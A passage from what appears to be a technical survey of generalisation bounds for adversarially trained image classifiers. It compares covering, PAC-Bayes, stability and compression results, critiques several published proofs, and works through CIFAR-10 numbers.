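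The amount this surrogate subtracts from the margin depends on the weights but not on the image. It therefore plays the same role as 2Λε in the direct route, and a grid of thresholds would make the attack's contribution to the complexity only logarithmic, even without a limit on b₁. Small l1 norms would still help, because they reduce the subtracted amount and so lower the first term of the bound.

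A surrogate loss that can fall below the worst-case loss gives a weaker result. Xiao and colleagues list one such surrogate, by Gao and Wang, which uses the loss after a single gradient step. A bound on that loss covers only this attack and does not bound the adversarial risk.

### Covering the attacks

Awasthi and colleagues bound the complexity of the true adversarial margins for two-class networks with one hidden layer. Suppose that each of the h hidden neurons has weights of l_p norm at most W, that the output weights have l1 norm at most U, and that no pixel value exceeds 1. If the activation function has slope at most 1 and is 0 at 0, the complexity under an l-infinity attack is at most

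$$\frac{WU(1+\varepsilon)\,d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt m}\Big(1+\sqrt{d(h+1)\ln 36}\Big).$$

For p = 1 the bound grows like √d, and for p = 2 like d. An l1 limit removes the factor in front of the bracket, as for linear classifiers, but not the √d inside it. That √d remains even when ε = 0, so it has little to do with the attack. With p = 1, W = U = 1 and 100 hidden neurons, the bound for CIFAR-10 is 4.9, although no score of such a network can exceed 1 without an attack.

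A second theorem in the same paper replaces √(dh) with the number of patterns of active and inactive neurons that the attacked training images can produce. It covers only l_r attacks with r strictly between 1 and infinity. It can still be used for l-infinity attacks, because an l-infinity box of radius ε fits inside an l_r ball of radius d^{1/r}ε, which is only 2.7ε for r = ln d (about 8 for CIFAR-10). The training error must then be measured under the larger l_r attack. The number of patterns is a larger obstacle. Under further assumptions, Awasthi and colleagues show that one of the two counts in their bound is at most h to a power of order 1/ε². At the usual radius, this exponent exceeds 100 even after ε is enlarged to 2.7ε.

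For networks of any depth, Mustafa and colleagues replace the box of perturbations with a finite grid. If the loss changes little between neighbouring grid points, the worst grid point is nearly as bad as the worst perturbation. The proof then adds every grid perturbation to every training image and covers the ordinary losses on the resulting, very large sample. A cover that is accurate on this whole sample is also accurate for the worst grid perturbation of each image, so the proof does not have to treat the maximisation separately.

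With only three grid values per pixel, each CIFAR-10 image would have 3^3072 altered copies, a number with 1,466 digits. The proof still works because its covering bounds grow only with the logarithm of the sample size, and the complexity grows with the square root of that logarithm. For m = 50,000, this square root is 3.3 without an attack and 58 with the three-value grid. In general, the grid contributes a factor of order √d.

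The full complexity term in their bound is, for some constant C,

$$\frac{C\,L\,(B+\varepsilon\sqrt d)}{\gamma\sqrt m}\ \prod_{l=1}^L s_l\ \Big(\sum_{l=1}^L\frac{a_l^2}{s_l^2}\Big)^{1/2}\ \ln m\ \sqrt{d\,\ln\frac{6\varepsilon\lambda m}{\gamma}+\text{further logarithms}},$$

where B limits the l2 norm of the images, a_l the l2 norm of the weights in layer l, and λ the change in the loss per unit of l-infinity distance. One factor of √d comes from measuring images in l2 and the attack in l-infinity, and the other comes from the grid. Together they make the bound grow like d. Applied to linear classifiers, the method also gives d where the exact formula gives √d, although it improves the dependence on the number of classes K from K^{3/2} to a logarithm.

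The second √d comes from the dimension of the set of attacks, which can differ from the dimension of the images. Mustafa and colleagues also study an attacker who rotates and shears the image using four parameters. The exponent in the size of the grid is then 4 instead of d, and the bound depends on d only through logarithms.

They also prove that, for a smooth version of the margin loss, the complexity term shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m if the adversarial training loss is zero. This faster term is roughly the square of the one above, so it is smaller only when the one above is well below 1.

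### Covering the weights

Xiao and colleagues, who first published their result in 2022, cover the weights themselves. Their starting point is a lemma about two networks with ordinary losses h₁ and h₂ and worst-case losses h̃₁ and h̃₂ around an image. Suppose that h̃₁ is the larger, and let x̄ be the worst altered image for the first network. The second network's worst loss is at least its loss at x̄, so

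$$\tilde h_1-\tilde h_2\ \le\ h_1(\bar x)-h_2(\bar x).$$

The point x̄ is called an intermediate adversarial example. In the one-pixel example, x̄ is the image with value 0.6, where the margins differ by 2. The lemma replaces a comparison between two attacked images with a comparison at one image. It requires no formula for the attack and works for any network.

The position of x̄ depends on both networks, so a cover of layer outputs on fixed images still fails. But if the weight matrices of two networks are close, their scores are close on every input of limited size, including x̄. It is therefore enough to cover the set of possible weight matrices. Such a cover pays for every weight separately, and its logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of weights P. For two classes, a loss with slope at most 1 and pixels between 0 and 1, the resulting complexity bound under an l-infinity attack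 is

$$\frac{24\,(1+\varepsilon)\sqrt d}{\sqrt m}\,\sqrt{P\ln(3L)}\,\prod_{l=1}^L M_l,$$

where M_l limits the Frobenius norm of layer l, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If M_l limits the (1,∞)-norm instead, the factor √d disappears.

The number of weights P includes the dh₁ weights in the first layer, so the bound grows like d under Frobenius limits and like √d under (1,∞)-limits. The attack accounts for almost none of this growth, as in the result of Awasthi and colleagues. Setting ε = 0 lowers the bound for CIFAR-10 by 3%. For ten layers with ten million weights and m = 50,000, the (1,∞)-norm version of the bound is about 650 times the product of the norms.

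For a suitable activation function and dataset, Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (B + ε)ΠM_l/√m, where B limits the norm of the images. This bound contains neither width nor depth, so the factor √(P ln(3L)) may come from the proof alone.

### Uniform covers

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, try to keep the intermediate adversarial example without making the bound depend on the number of weights. The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky avoids this dependence with Maurey's sampling lemma, which approximates a matrix by an average of a few matrices with one non-zero entry each. The number of candidates depends on the matrix's norm, and on its dimensions only through a logarithm. Their proof applies the lemma to fixed inputs. *Bridging the Gap* introduces uniform covers, which are finite sets of weight matrices that approximate a layer's outputs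 for every possible collection of attacked inputs.

The published definition is slightly too weak for the proof because it allows the approximating matrix W′ to depend on the inputs. In the proof, the inputs come from the intermediate adversarial example, which depends on both networks and therefore on W′, so the choice of W′ is circular. The proof requires a single W′ that works for all inputs.

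Applying Maurey's lemma to the weight matrix W itself seems to repair this. If the absolute values of its entries sum to at most a, an average of k sampled matrices can come within Frobenius distance a/√k of W. For every input x, attacked or not,

$$\|(W-W')x\|_2\ \le\ \|W-W'\|_F\,\|x\|_2\ \le\ \frac{a}{\sqrt k}\,\|x\|_2 .$$

Moving W′ to a nearby member of the class, so that it obeys the spectral limit, at most doubles the distance. The cover then has the published size up to a constant in its logarithm. The covering-number theorem for the whole network also lacks some squares as printed, but the final bound has the powers that the argument gives. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for activation functions with slope at most 1,

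$$\tilde R(f)\le\frac1m\#\{i:\rho_\varepsilon(f;x_i,y_i)\le\gamma\}+\tilde O\bigg(\frac{\tilde B}{\gamma\sqrt m}\prod_{l=1}^L s_l\Big(\sum_{l=1}^L\big(a_l/s_l\big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}m}\bigg).$$

Õ hides constants and logarithms, a_l is an upper bound on the sum of the absolute values of the weights in layer l, and B̃ is the largest l2 norm of an attacked training image, which is at most B + ε√d under an l-infinity attack. This bound uses the true adversarial margins on the training set, unlike the direct route and the surrogates.

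The table shows how the complexity terms grow with d and the hidden width h under an l-infinity attack, with the weight norms and margin held fixed and logarithms ignored. The first three bounds can also depend on d through the training error.

| Bound | Loss on the training set | Inputs of fixed l2 norm | Pixels between 0 and 1 | Growth with h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, with the 2017 bound | Ordinary margin, shifted by 2Λε | none | √d | none |
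| Khim and Loh, tree transform | Surrogate | none | √d | none |
| Yin and colleagues, one hidden layer | Surrogate | none | √d | none |
| Awasthi and colleagues, one hidden layer, l1 limits | Adversarial | √d | √d | √h |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Adversarial | d | d | none |
| Xiao and colleagues, Frobenius limits | Adversarial | d | d | up to h |
| Xiao and colleagues, (1,∞)-limits | Adversarial | √d | √d | up to h |
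| *Bridging the Gap* | Adversarial | √d | √d | none |

### How far the 2024 bound matches the ordinary one

*Bridging the Gap* claims to match the best-known ordinary bounds, and concludes that ordinary and robust generalisation have nearly identical complexity. It matches the bound in the first version of the paper by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which uses the sum of absolute weights a_l. Their later version uses the smaller (2,1)-norm, but its cover depends on the training inputs and so does not carry over to inputs the attacker chooses.

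The inequality in *Bridging the Gap* allows the two norms to differ by a factor of √d in the first layer, although the paper describes the difference as minor. For neurons with Gaussian random weights, a₁ is about 44 times the (2,1)-norm at d = 3,072 and about 18 times in a layer whose neurons each have 512 inputs. The norms are nearly equal only in sparse layers, where each neuron uses few inputs.

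The claim that the bound is strictly tighter than that of Mustafa and colleagues relies on the same inequality. The comparison restates their result with (2,1)-norms, although their paper uses l2 norms, and assumes that a_l exceeds the (2,1)-norm by a factor of at most √d. For a hidden layer, this factor can be as large as the square root of the preceding layer's width, so the claim can fail when hidden layers are much wider than the input.

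The match also requires replacing B with B̃. *Bridging the Gap* calls the effect of d on B̃ minimal and suggests rescaling the norms. That description is fair for pixels between 0 and 1, where B̃ is barely larger than B. But for CIFAR-10 images scaled to l2 norm at most 1, an attack with ε = 8/255 raises the norm limit from B = 1 to B̃ = 2.74, and B̃ grows with d.

This √d may be avoidable, because the theorem already limits the l1 norms of the weights. For a single layer and two classes, the theorem's attack term is of order εa₁√d/√m, while the exact analysis of linear classifiers gives at most εa₁/(2√m). The lower bound of Yin and colleagues does not show that the √d is necessary for deep networks under this limit, because the classifiers that produce its √d have l1 norms that grow with d.

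Two learning problems can have equal upper bounds without being equally hard. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the Rademacher bounds for linear classifiers are nearly the same with and without the attack, even though achieving robustness takes far more examples than achieving ordinary accuracy.

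## PAC-Bayes and stability bounds

Covering-number and Rademacher bounds must hold for every network in a class, including networks that training would never produce. PAC-Bayes bounds grow with the distance between a network's weights and a guess made before training, and stability bounds depend on the training algorithm.

### Noise on the weights

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a network with random weights. Take the learned weights w, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and call the resulting distribution Q. Before seeing the data, fix a second distribution P, for example the same noise centred on zero. The price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, a measure of how much they differ, which here equals KL = ‖w‖₂²/(2σ²). With probability at least 1 − δ, the average adversarial risk of networks drawn from Q exceeds their average adversarial training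 error by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\,(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2m/\delta))}{m-1}}.$$

If ‖w‖₂ = 10 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000 and this term is 0.90 for m = 50,000 and δ = 0.01. Raising σ to 1 lowers the term to 0.10, but that much noise may ruin the predictions and raise the training error.

Neither d nor ε appears in this formula. They enter when the bound is for the trained network without noise. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) shows that such a bound requires noise that, with probability at least one half, changes the adversarial margin between any two classes by less than γ/2 on every input. The more sensitive the margins are to the weights, the smaller σ must be and the larger the divergence becomes.

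### From one attack to all attacks

*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) proves separate bounds for three attack algorithms. One of these, the fast gradient method (FGM), takes a single step of length ε along the gradient of the loss. The FGM bound compares the error under FGM on fresh data with that on the training set. Experiments can measure this error, but the bound doesn't cover the adversarial risk.

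The proof has to control how far the attacked image moves when the weights change. FGM uses only the direction of the gradient, and if the gradient is nearly zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse it. Farnia and colleagues therefore assume that the gradient has length at least κ everywhere near the data, and that the activation functions are smooth, which excludes ReLU. Their bound contains the factor

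$$1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\Big(\prod_{l=1}^L s_l\Big)\sum_{l=1}^L\prod_{j=1}^l s_j,$$

where s_l is the spectral norm of layer l. For ten layers with spectral norm 2, this is 1 plus about 2.1 million times ε/κ. The usual loss flattens out as a network grows confident, so successful training can itself make κ small. Farnia and colleagues report checking the assumption on standard image tasks, but Xiao and colleagues object that it is hard to verify and that the bound becomes infinite without it.

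The 2018 theory suggested a useful training method, which limits the spectral norm of every layer. On CIFAR-10 with an l2 radius of 2.44, this method raised AlexNet's test accuracy by 9 points under the FGM attack and 11 points under its iterated version.

Xiao and colleagues remove the extra factor by comparing the margins of two networks at a single attacked image, as in the covering proofs, instead of their outputs on two different ones. No gradient assumption is needed, and the result covers the true worst-case attack. For ReLU networks and an l2 attack,

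$$\tilde R(f)\le\frac1m\#\{i:\rho_\varepsilon(f;x_i,y_i)\le\gamma\}+O\Bigg(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi+\ln(Lm/\delta)}{\gamma^2m}}\Bigg),\qquad \Phi=\prod_{l=1}^L s_l^2\sum_{l=1}^L\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{s_l^2}.$$

Here B bounds the l2 norm of the images, so B + ε bounds the norm of the attacked images. The product of B + ε and the layers' spectral norms bounds the size of the scores. The ratio ‖W_l‖_F²/s_l² lies between 1 and the rank of the layer, and is small if the layer stretches inputs mainly in a few directions. The factors L² and h ln(Lh) come from the noise, which affects L layers of width up to h. Setting ε = 0 gives the bound that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro proved in 2017 for networks without an attacker.

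### The l-infinity version on CIFAR-10

Under an l-infinity attack, B + ε becomes B + ε√d, where B is the maximum l2 norm of the inputs and d is their dimension. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the attack raises the main term of the bound by 174% if the images have l2 norm at most 1, but by only 3% if pixels lie between 0 and 1, because B is then √d.

A second factor of √d comes from h. Xiao and colleagues define h as a limit on the number of neurons in a layer, and their proof limits the spectral norm of the noise in each layer to σ√(2h ln(4Lh)). But each neuron in the first layer has d weights, so the noise on a single neuron has l2 norm about σ√d. For a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons, the proof's limit is 37σ, while the noise on one neuron has norm 55σ for CIFAR-10. Taking h to be at least d repairs the proof. The generalisation bound then grows like d under an l-infinity attack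 if the norms of the weights and images stay fixed and no layer is wider than the input.

Noise of equal size on every weight also suits sparse classifiers poorly. For example, two linear classifiers can both have l2 norm 1 while one uses a single pixel value and the other spreads its weight evenly over all 3,072. Noise with σ = 0.003 gives the first classifier 3,071 small new weights, all of which an l-infinity attacker can exploit, and this reduces its margin by about 0.23 at ε = 8/255. For the second, the noise mostly cancels in the l1 norm, and the attacker's effect typically changes by only about 0.005. The sparse classifier is less sensitive to the attack but tolerates less noise, so its bound has a larger KL term.

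The bound is far too large to predict a generalisation gap. An adversarial margin can't exceed √2·B times the product of the spectral norms, so the first term is 1 for any γ above that limit. For any smaller γ, the constants in the proof make the second term greater than 2.5 for every CIFAR-10 network with at least two layers, and greater than 60 once h is at least 3,072. Xiao and colleagues computed the bound for VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, with and without adversarial training.

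| Dataset | Ordinary gap | Robust gap | Ordinary bound | Robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | 9.67% | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 3.23 × 10⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | 51.41% | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | 78.82% | 3.41 × 10¹¹ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

They argue that the extra terms in earlier bounds were artefacts of the proofs, and that adversarial training probably widens the generalisation gap by increasing Φ relative to the margin. The bounds rank the datasets correctly, but from MNIST to CIFAR-10 the ratio of robust to ordinary gap falls from 8.6 to 5.6, while the ratio of the bounds rises from 2.4 to 45. The complexity Φ is therefore at best a rough indicator of the gap.

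Keeping the weights random avoids converting the bound into one for a single network, which would loosen it. Xiao and colleagues cite a non-vacuous bound for stochastic networks under adversarial attack, which Mustafa and co-authors derived in 2023.

### S2O

Jin and colleagues extend the 2023 bound to noise that is correlated between weights, and base their training method S2O on the result. For each layer, the extended bound also depends on −ln det R, where R is the correlation matrix of the noise, and on a combination of the spectral norms of two smaller matrices that describe correlations between rows and between columns. The bound is lower when the determinant is large and the spectral norms are small.

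This argument is a weak reason to change how networks are trained. The determinant of a correlation matrix is at most 1, with equality only when the noise is independent, and the spectral norms are also smallest then. Anyone applying the theorem can choose independent noise for any network. Allowing correlated noise therefore never improves this bound, and the theorem does not show that a network with correlated weights generalises worse.

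The method estimates the correlations from the network's activations and adds a penalty on them to the adversarial loss. To save time, the experiments apply the penalty only to the last layer, which still lengthens training by about 20%. The theorem covers l2 attacks, but most experiments use l-infinity attacks. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Jin and colleagues report the following percentages.

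| Weight of the penalty | PGD accuracy, training | PGD accuracy, test | Gap | AutoAttack accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 48.3 |
| 0.3 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 46.5 |

At a weight of 0.1, most of the reduction in the gap comes from better test accuracy. At 0.3 the gap is smaller still, but the network does worse under AutoAttack than one trained without the penalty. Adding S2O to a wider network already trained with TRADES and AWP also raised PGD accuracy from 59.67% to 61.12% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 56.2% to 55.9%. The penalty helps at moderate strength, but these results don't test the theorem, because Jin and colleagues don't report the bound's value for any trained network.

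### Replacing one training example

A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes its output. If such a replacement changes the expected loss on any example by at most b, then the expected gap between the loss on fresh data and the loss on the training set is also at most b. This is because a training example differs from a fresh one only in having been used for training. The result applies to the average loss rather than the error rate, and it bounds the gap on average over training sets rather than with high probability.

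Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using one example at a time, can be analysed by comparing two runs on datasets that differ in a single example. Assume that the loss is convex in the weights, changes by at most G per unit of distance between weight vectors, and is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a constant times that distance. With small enough steps, an update on a shared example never moves the two runs apart. An update on the differing example moves them apart by at most 2αG, where α is the step size, and this happens on average once in m steps. After T steps, the expected distance between the runs is therefore at most 2GαT/m, so the expected generalisation gap is at most 2G²αT/m.

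The adversarial loss is generally not smooth, even if the ordinary loss is. A classifier with one weight w and one input pixel x shows this when the loss is minus the margin. For y = +1, the ordinary loss is −wx, which is linear in w. The adversarial loss is −wx + ε|w|, and its slope jumps by 2ε at w = 0, where the attacker switches between darkening and brightening the pixel. Two training runs whose weights are on either side of this kink can move apart even when they use the same example.

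Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, limit the size of such jumps. Let G_x be the most that the gradient with respect to the weights can change per unit of change in the input, measured in the attack norm. The gradient of the adversarial loss then jumps by at most 2G_xε, and each step can add α times this amount to the distance between the runs. For a convex loss and a constant step size,

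$$\mathbb E[\text{gap}]\le\Big(2GG_x\varepsilon+\frac{2G^2}{m}\Big)\alpha T.$$

With G = G_x = 1, ε = 8/255 and m = 50,000, the attack term is about 1,570 times the other term. The attack term does not shrink with more data, unlike the complexity terms in the Rademacher and PAC-Bayes bounds.

Papers on stability differ mainly in how they handle points where the adversarial loss is not smooth. As Xiao and colleagues recount, Farnia and Ozdaglar assumed in 2021 that the attacker's problem is strongly concave, so that the best perturbation is unique and varies smoothly with the weights. This makes the adversarial loss smooth, so the ordinary bound applies, but the assumption fails for real networks. Xing, Song and Cheng, also in 2021, did not assume smoothness and used a general bound whose extra term is of order G²α√T. That term does not depend on the attack strength ε.

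*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) averages over the examples instead of taking the worst replacement. Its bounds depend on the data distribution, grow with ε and reduce to the ordinary training case at ε = 0. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) again assume a convex, smooth ordinary loss. They prove the 2022 bound for several computers that train jointly on separate data, with m as the total number of examples. They also assume a unique worst perturbation, but this assumption fails for a linear classifier under an l-infinity attack whenever a weight is zero. In their logistic-regression experiments under l2 attacks, the gap grew with both ε and T.

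### Training time and robust overfitting

The factor αT may explain robust overfitting, because longer training lowers the training loss but raises the stability bound. Xiao and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound on how far the final adversarial risk exceeds the best possible one. Apart from a term for the step size, this bound is the gap bound plus D²/(αT), where D measures the distance to the best weights. With all constants equal to 1 and m = 50,000, the best value of αT is about 158 without an attack, 8 at ε = 2/255 and 4 at ε = 8/255. This fits the finding of Wei and colleagues that robust overfitting is more severe at the larger radius. The result also supports early stopping, and Xiao and colleagues show that averaging the weights during training improves stability too. *PRBench* adopts the same approximate smoothness and also attributes robust overfitting partly to the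 extra term.

However, the bound adds the largest possible jump at every step, although two runs may rarely be on opposite sides of a kink. With G = G_x = 1 and constants ignored, the older √T bound becomes the smaller of the two after about 250 steps at ε = 8/255, long before the end of the first epoch. Robust overfitting appears many epochs later, when the tighter bound is the older one, which does not contain ε. Xiao and colleagues prove that the distance between two runs can grow at least as fast as ε√T, but different weights can still give the same predictions. The convex theorem also excludes deep networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights.

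*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that, under conditions on data quality, class separation and ε, there exist large networks with arbitrarily small adversarial training error and good robust generalisation. The proof constructs such networks but does not show that SGD finds them.

### Dimension in the stability constants

No d appears in the stability bound, but G and G_x can both grow with it. For a linear classifier with minus the margin as its loss, the gradient with respect to the weights is −yx. An l-infinity change of size ε can move this gradient by ε√d in l2 distance, so G_x = √d. With pixels between 0 and 1, G can be as large as (1 + ε)√d. The attack term is then 2ε(1 + ε)d·αT, or about 199αT for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

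The factor √d in G_x can reflect a real jump in the gradient of the adversarial loss. This loss contains ε‖w‖₁, so if all d weights change sign at once, the gradient changes by 2ε√d, about 3.5 for CIFAR-10. If only k weights change sign, the change is 2ε√k. Stability bounds move the dimension into Lipschitz constants, while the l-infinity version of the PAC-Bayes bound still contains it explicitly. Replacing d with k in a stability bound would require showing that few weights cross zero during training. An l1 limit on the weights doesn't guarantee this, since it favours weights at or near zero.

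## Compression bounds for adversarial risk

A network that tolerates noise in its weights can be approximated by one with less precise weights, which has a shorter description. Compression bounds rely on finding a simpler classifier that behaves like the trained one on the training set, then applying Hoeffding's inequality to the finite set of possible simpler classifiers.

### Replacing a network with a shorter description

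Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) introduced the compression framework for networks without an attacker in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. Let A be a finite set of classifiers chosen before seeing the training data. A trained classifier f is compressible if some member g of A gives every class a score within γ of f's score on every training image. With high probability, the ordinary risk of g is then at most the fraction of training images on which f has a margin of at most γ, plus a term of order √(ln|A|/m), where |A| is the number of classifiers in A.

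The definition needs a small correction. If g's score for the correct class is lower by γ and its score for a rival class is higher by γ, the margin falls by 2γ, so the fraction should count margins up to 2γ. Alternatively, the definition could avoid the problem by comparing margins instead of scores.

ln|A| measures the length of the description. For m = 50,000, the term √(ln|A|/(2m)) is below 1 if ln|A| is below 100,000, or about 18 kilobytes. The term is below 0.1 only if the description fits in about 180 bytes. By comparison, ten million weights stored at 32 bits each take 40 megabytes.

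Only A has to be independent of the data; the choice of g can depend on the training images, so the bound can use properties of a particular network on a particular sample. Arora and colleagues found such a property in a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise with a tenth of the norm of a layer's input, and the noise shrank quickly as it passed through the later layers. Errors from compressing a layer shrink in the same way if they resemble random noise. The framework also allows a "helper string" of random numbers, drawn before the data, that does not count towards the description length.

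*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) combined a related PAC-Bayes bound with off-the-shelf compression software to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for modern convolutional networks, though these bounds apply to ordinary rather than adversarial risk.

### The adversarial theorem

Balda and colleagues put adversarial margins in place of ordinary ones. A classifier f is compressible under attack if some g in A satisfies

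$$\big|\rho_\varepsilon(g;x_i,y_i)-\rho_\varepsilon(f;x_i,y_i)\big|\le\gamma\qquad\text{for every training example } i.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every such pair then satisfies

$$\tilde R(g)\le\frac1m\#\{i:\rho_\varepsilon(f;x_i,y_i)\le\gamma\}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|A|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

To prove this, fix one member g of A. Whether an attack on g succeeds at example i depends only on (x_i, y_i), so the m outcomes are independent, and each is a success with probability R̃(g). Hoeffding's inequality gives

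$$\Pr\big[\tilde R(g)-\tilde R_m(g)\ge\tau\big]\le e^{-2m\tau^2}.$$

By the union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one member of A is at most |A|e^{−2mτ²}. This bound equals δ if τ is the square root in the theorem. So with probability at least 1 − δ, R̃(g) is below R̃_m(g) + τ for all members g of A at once, including the one that the compression selects based on the data.

The last step is to compare g with f on the training set. If an attack on g succeeds at a training example, the adversarial margin of g there is at most 0, so that of f is at most γ. The adversarial training error of g is therefore at most the fraction in the theorem, which completes the proof. If the compression works on all but a fraction ζ of the training images, the same argument gives the bound with ζ added.

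Neither d nor ε appears in the theorem, which can be proved without analysing the maximisation over perturbations. Instead, d and ε affect how large A must be. Balda and colleagues rightly call the theorem a trivial extension of the ordinary one, but A is harder to construct. An attacker chooses the perturbation to suit g's weights, and can therefore exploit compression errors that would diminish under random noise alone.

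### From the compressed classifier to the original

The theorem bounds the adversarial risk of g, not of f, as Balda and colleagues acknowledge. The risk of f can be much higher. Suppose A contains a single good classifier h, and f agrees with h on the perturbation boxes around the training images but gives the wrong label everywhere else. Then f is compressible with γ = 0, and the theorem correctly certifies h, but f fails on nearly all new images.

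The problem disappears if compression changes the adversarial margin by at most γ on every possible input, not just on the training images. Then, if an attack on f succeeds at a fresh example, g has an adversarial margin of at most γ on that example. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the event that g's margin is at most γ gives the same bound for f, with the training error counting every image on which f has an adversarial margin of at most 2γ.

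Low-rank truncation is a compression of this kind. Arora and colleagues remove the small singular values of each layer's weight matrix so that it takes fewer numbers to describe. This lets them recover the ordinary spectral bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli, McAllester and Srebro in a few lines. The error they allow depends only on the length of the input, so the argument also covers attacked images once we replace the length limit B with B + ε√d. The resulting adversarial bound applies to the original network and contains essentially the same quantities as the PAC-Bayes bound of Xiao and colleagues. It grows with d in the same way, but its second factor of √d comes from the d entries in each singular vector of the first layer.

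Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, give a more general answer for ordinary losses. They write the generalisation gap of f as the gap of g plus a remainder, which is the average difference between the two losses on fresh data minus the same average on the training set. The gap of g is small because g belongs to a simple class G. To control the remainder, they assume that training returns a member of a larger class F, and let r be the root-mean-square distance between the scores of f and g on the training set. With high probability, the mean-square distance on fresh data is then at most 2(r² + r∗²), where r∗ depends on the complexity of the differences between members of F and G.

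The remainder therefore involves only pairs of functions that lie close together. The Rademacher complexity of such a restricted set, its local Rademacher complexity, can be much smaller than that of all pairs. If r∗ is small enough, the result is informally

$$R(f)\le R_m(f)+O\Big(\mathfrak R(G)+\frac r{\sqrt m}+\frac1{\sqrt m}\Big),$$

with R and R_m for average losses. Bounds for the compressed network contain r itself instead of r/√m, so the bound for the original network can even be the tighter one.

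The drawback of this bound is its condition on F. If F contains the classifier f of the extreme case for every possible training set, it is so rich that r∗ is large and the bound is useless. In the main example, the singular values of every layer decay at a polynomial rate, so the leading term depends on the number of neurons instead of the number of weights. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, this reduces the term by a factor of about 32, all else being equal. If F contains all networks of a given size, the bound again depends on the number of weights, which Suzuki and colleagues call unavoidable.

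This theorem seems to have no published version for adversarial risk. Its general form should carry over, because the proof works for any bounded functions of (x, y), and adversarial margins are such functions. One would have to measure the distance between f and g by their adversarial margins, since two networks can agree on an image and disagree elsewhere in its box. A good bound on the local complexity of these margins over F is still missing. The covering bounds for adversarial margins of deep networks all grow at least like √d for ordinary pixel values, so transferring the theorem would not by itself remove the dependence on dimension.

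Other replies to the objection also concern ordinary risk. *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2021) proves a bound for the original network when deleting its small weights has little effect. The bound improves with compressibility, but its complexity term never falls below 2√(P ln m/m), where P is the number of weights. For ten million weights and m = 50,000, this is about 93. Work on bounds for the trained network itself continues, for example in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025).

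### Random projection

For a two-class linear classifier, the adversarial margin is y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁. A compressed weight vector ŵ therefore has to reproduce both w's inner products with the m training images and its l1 norm. Suppose that ‖w‖₁ = 1 and no pixel value exceeds 1 in absolute value.

Without an attacker, Arora and colleagues use random projection. They draw k Gaussian vectors v₁, …, v_k as the helper string, store the k numbers ⟨v_j, w⟩, and reconstruct

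$$\hat w=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\langle v_j,w\rangle\,v_j .$$

If w and the images have l2 norm at most 1, a random projection to k dimensions, with k of order ln(m)/γ², preserves all m inner products between w and the images to within γ with high probability. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that random projections nearly preserve lengths and angles. The resulting complexity term is of order 1/(γ√m), up to logarithmic factors.

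The reconstruction leaves noise of size about ‖w‖₂/√k on every pixel. This noise mostly cancels in an inner product with a fixed image, but it adds up in the l1 norm. For the classifier that uses a single pixel, with d = 3,072 and k = 1,000, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.032 per pixel and raises the l1 norm from 1 to about 78. At ε = 8/255, the attack lowers the compressed classifier's margin by 2.5, compared with 0.03 for the original, whose scores never exceed 1. Keeping the extra loss of margin below 0.1 would require storing about 590,000 numbers to describe 3,072 weights.

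Balda and colleagues conclude that preserving both quantities by projection "seems unattainable unless additional assumptions are made". They then assume effective sparsity, which means roughly that a few large weights account for most of the l1 norm.

### Random coordinates and the m^(−1/3) rate

Before making that assumption, they try keeping a random selection of pixels. The method keeps pixel i with probability p_i, which is proportional to |w_i| and capped at 1, and changes its weight to w_i/p_i. It sets the other weights to zero. The new weight vector ŵ equals w on average, and ‖ŵ‖₁ equals ‖w‖₁ on average, so the expected adversarial margin for every image is the same as under w.

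If K is the expected number of surviving pixels, the variance of the adversarial margin is at most (1 + ε)²/K. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, then limits the probability of an error above γ to

$$\zeta=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{K\gamma^2}.$$

Some selection fails on at most about a fraction ζ of the training images, and the theorem then applies with ζ added. Apart from logarithms, the bound exceeds the training term by

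$$\zeta+\sqrt{\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{\zeta\gamma^2m}} .$$

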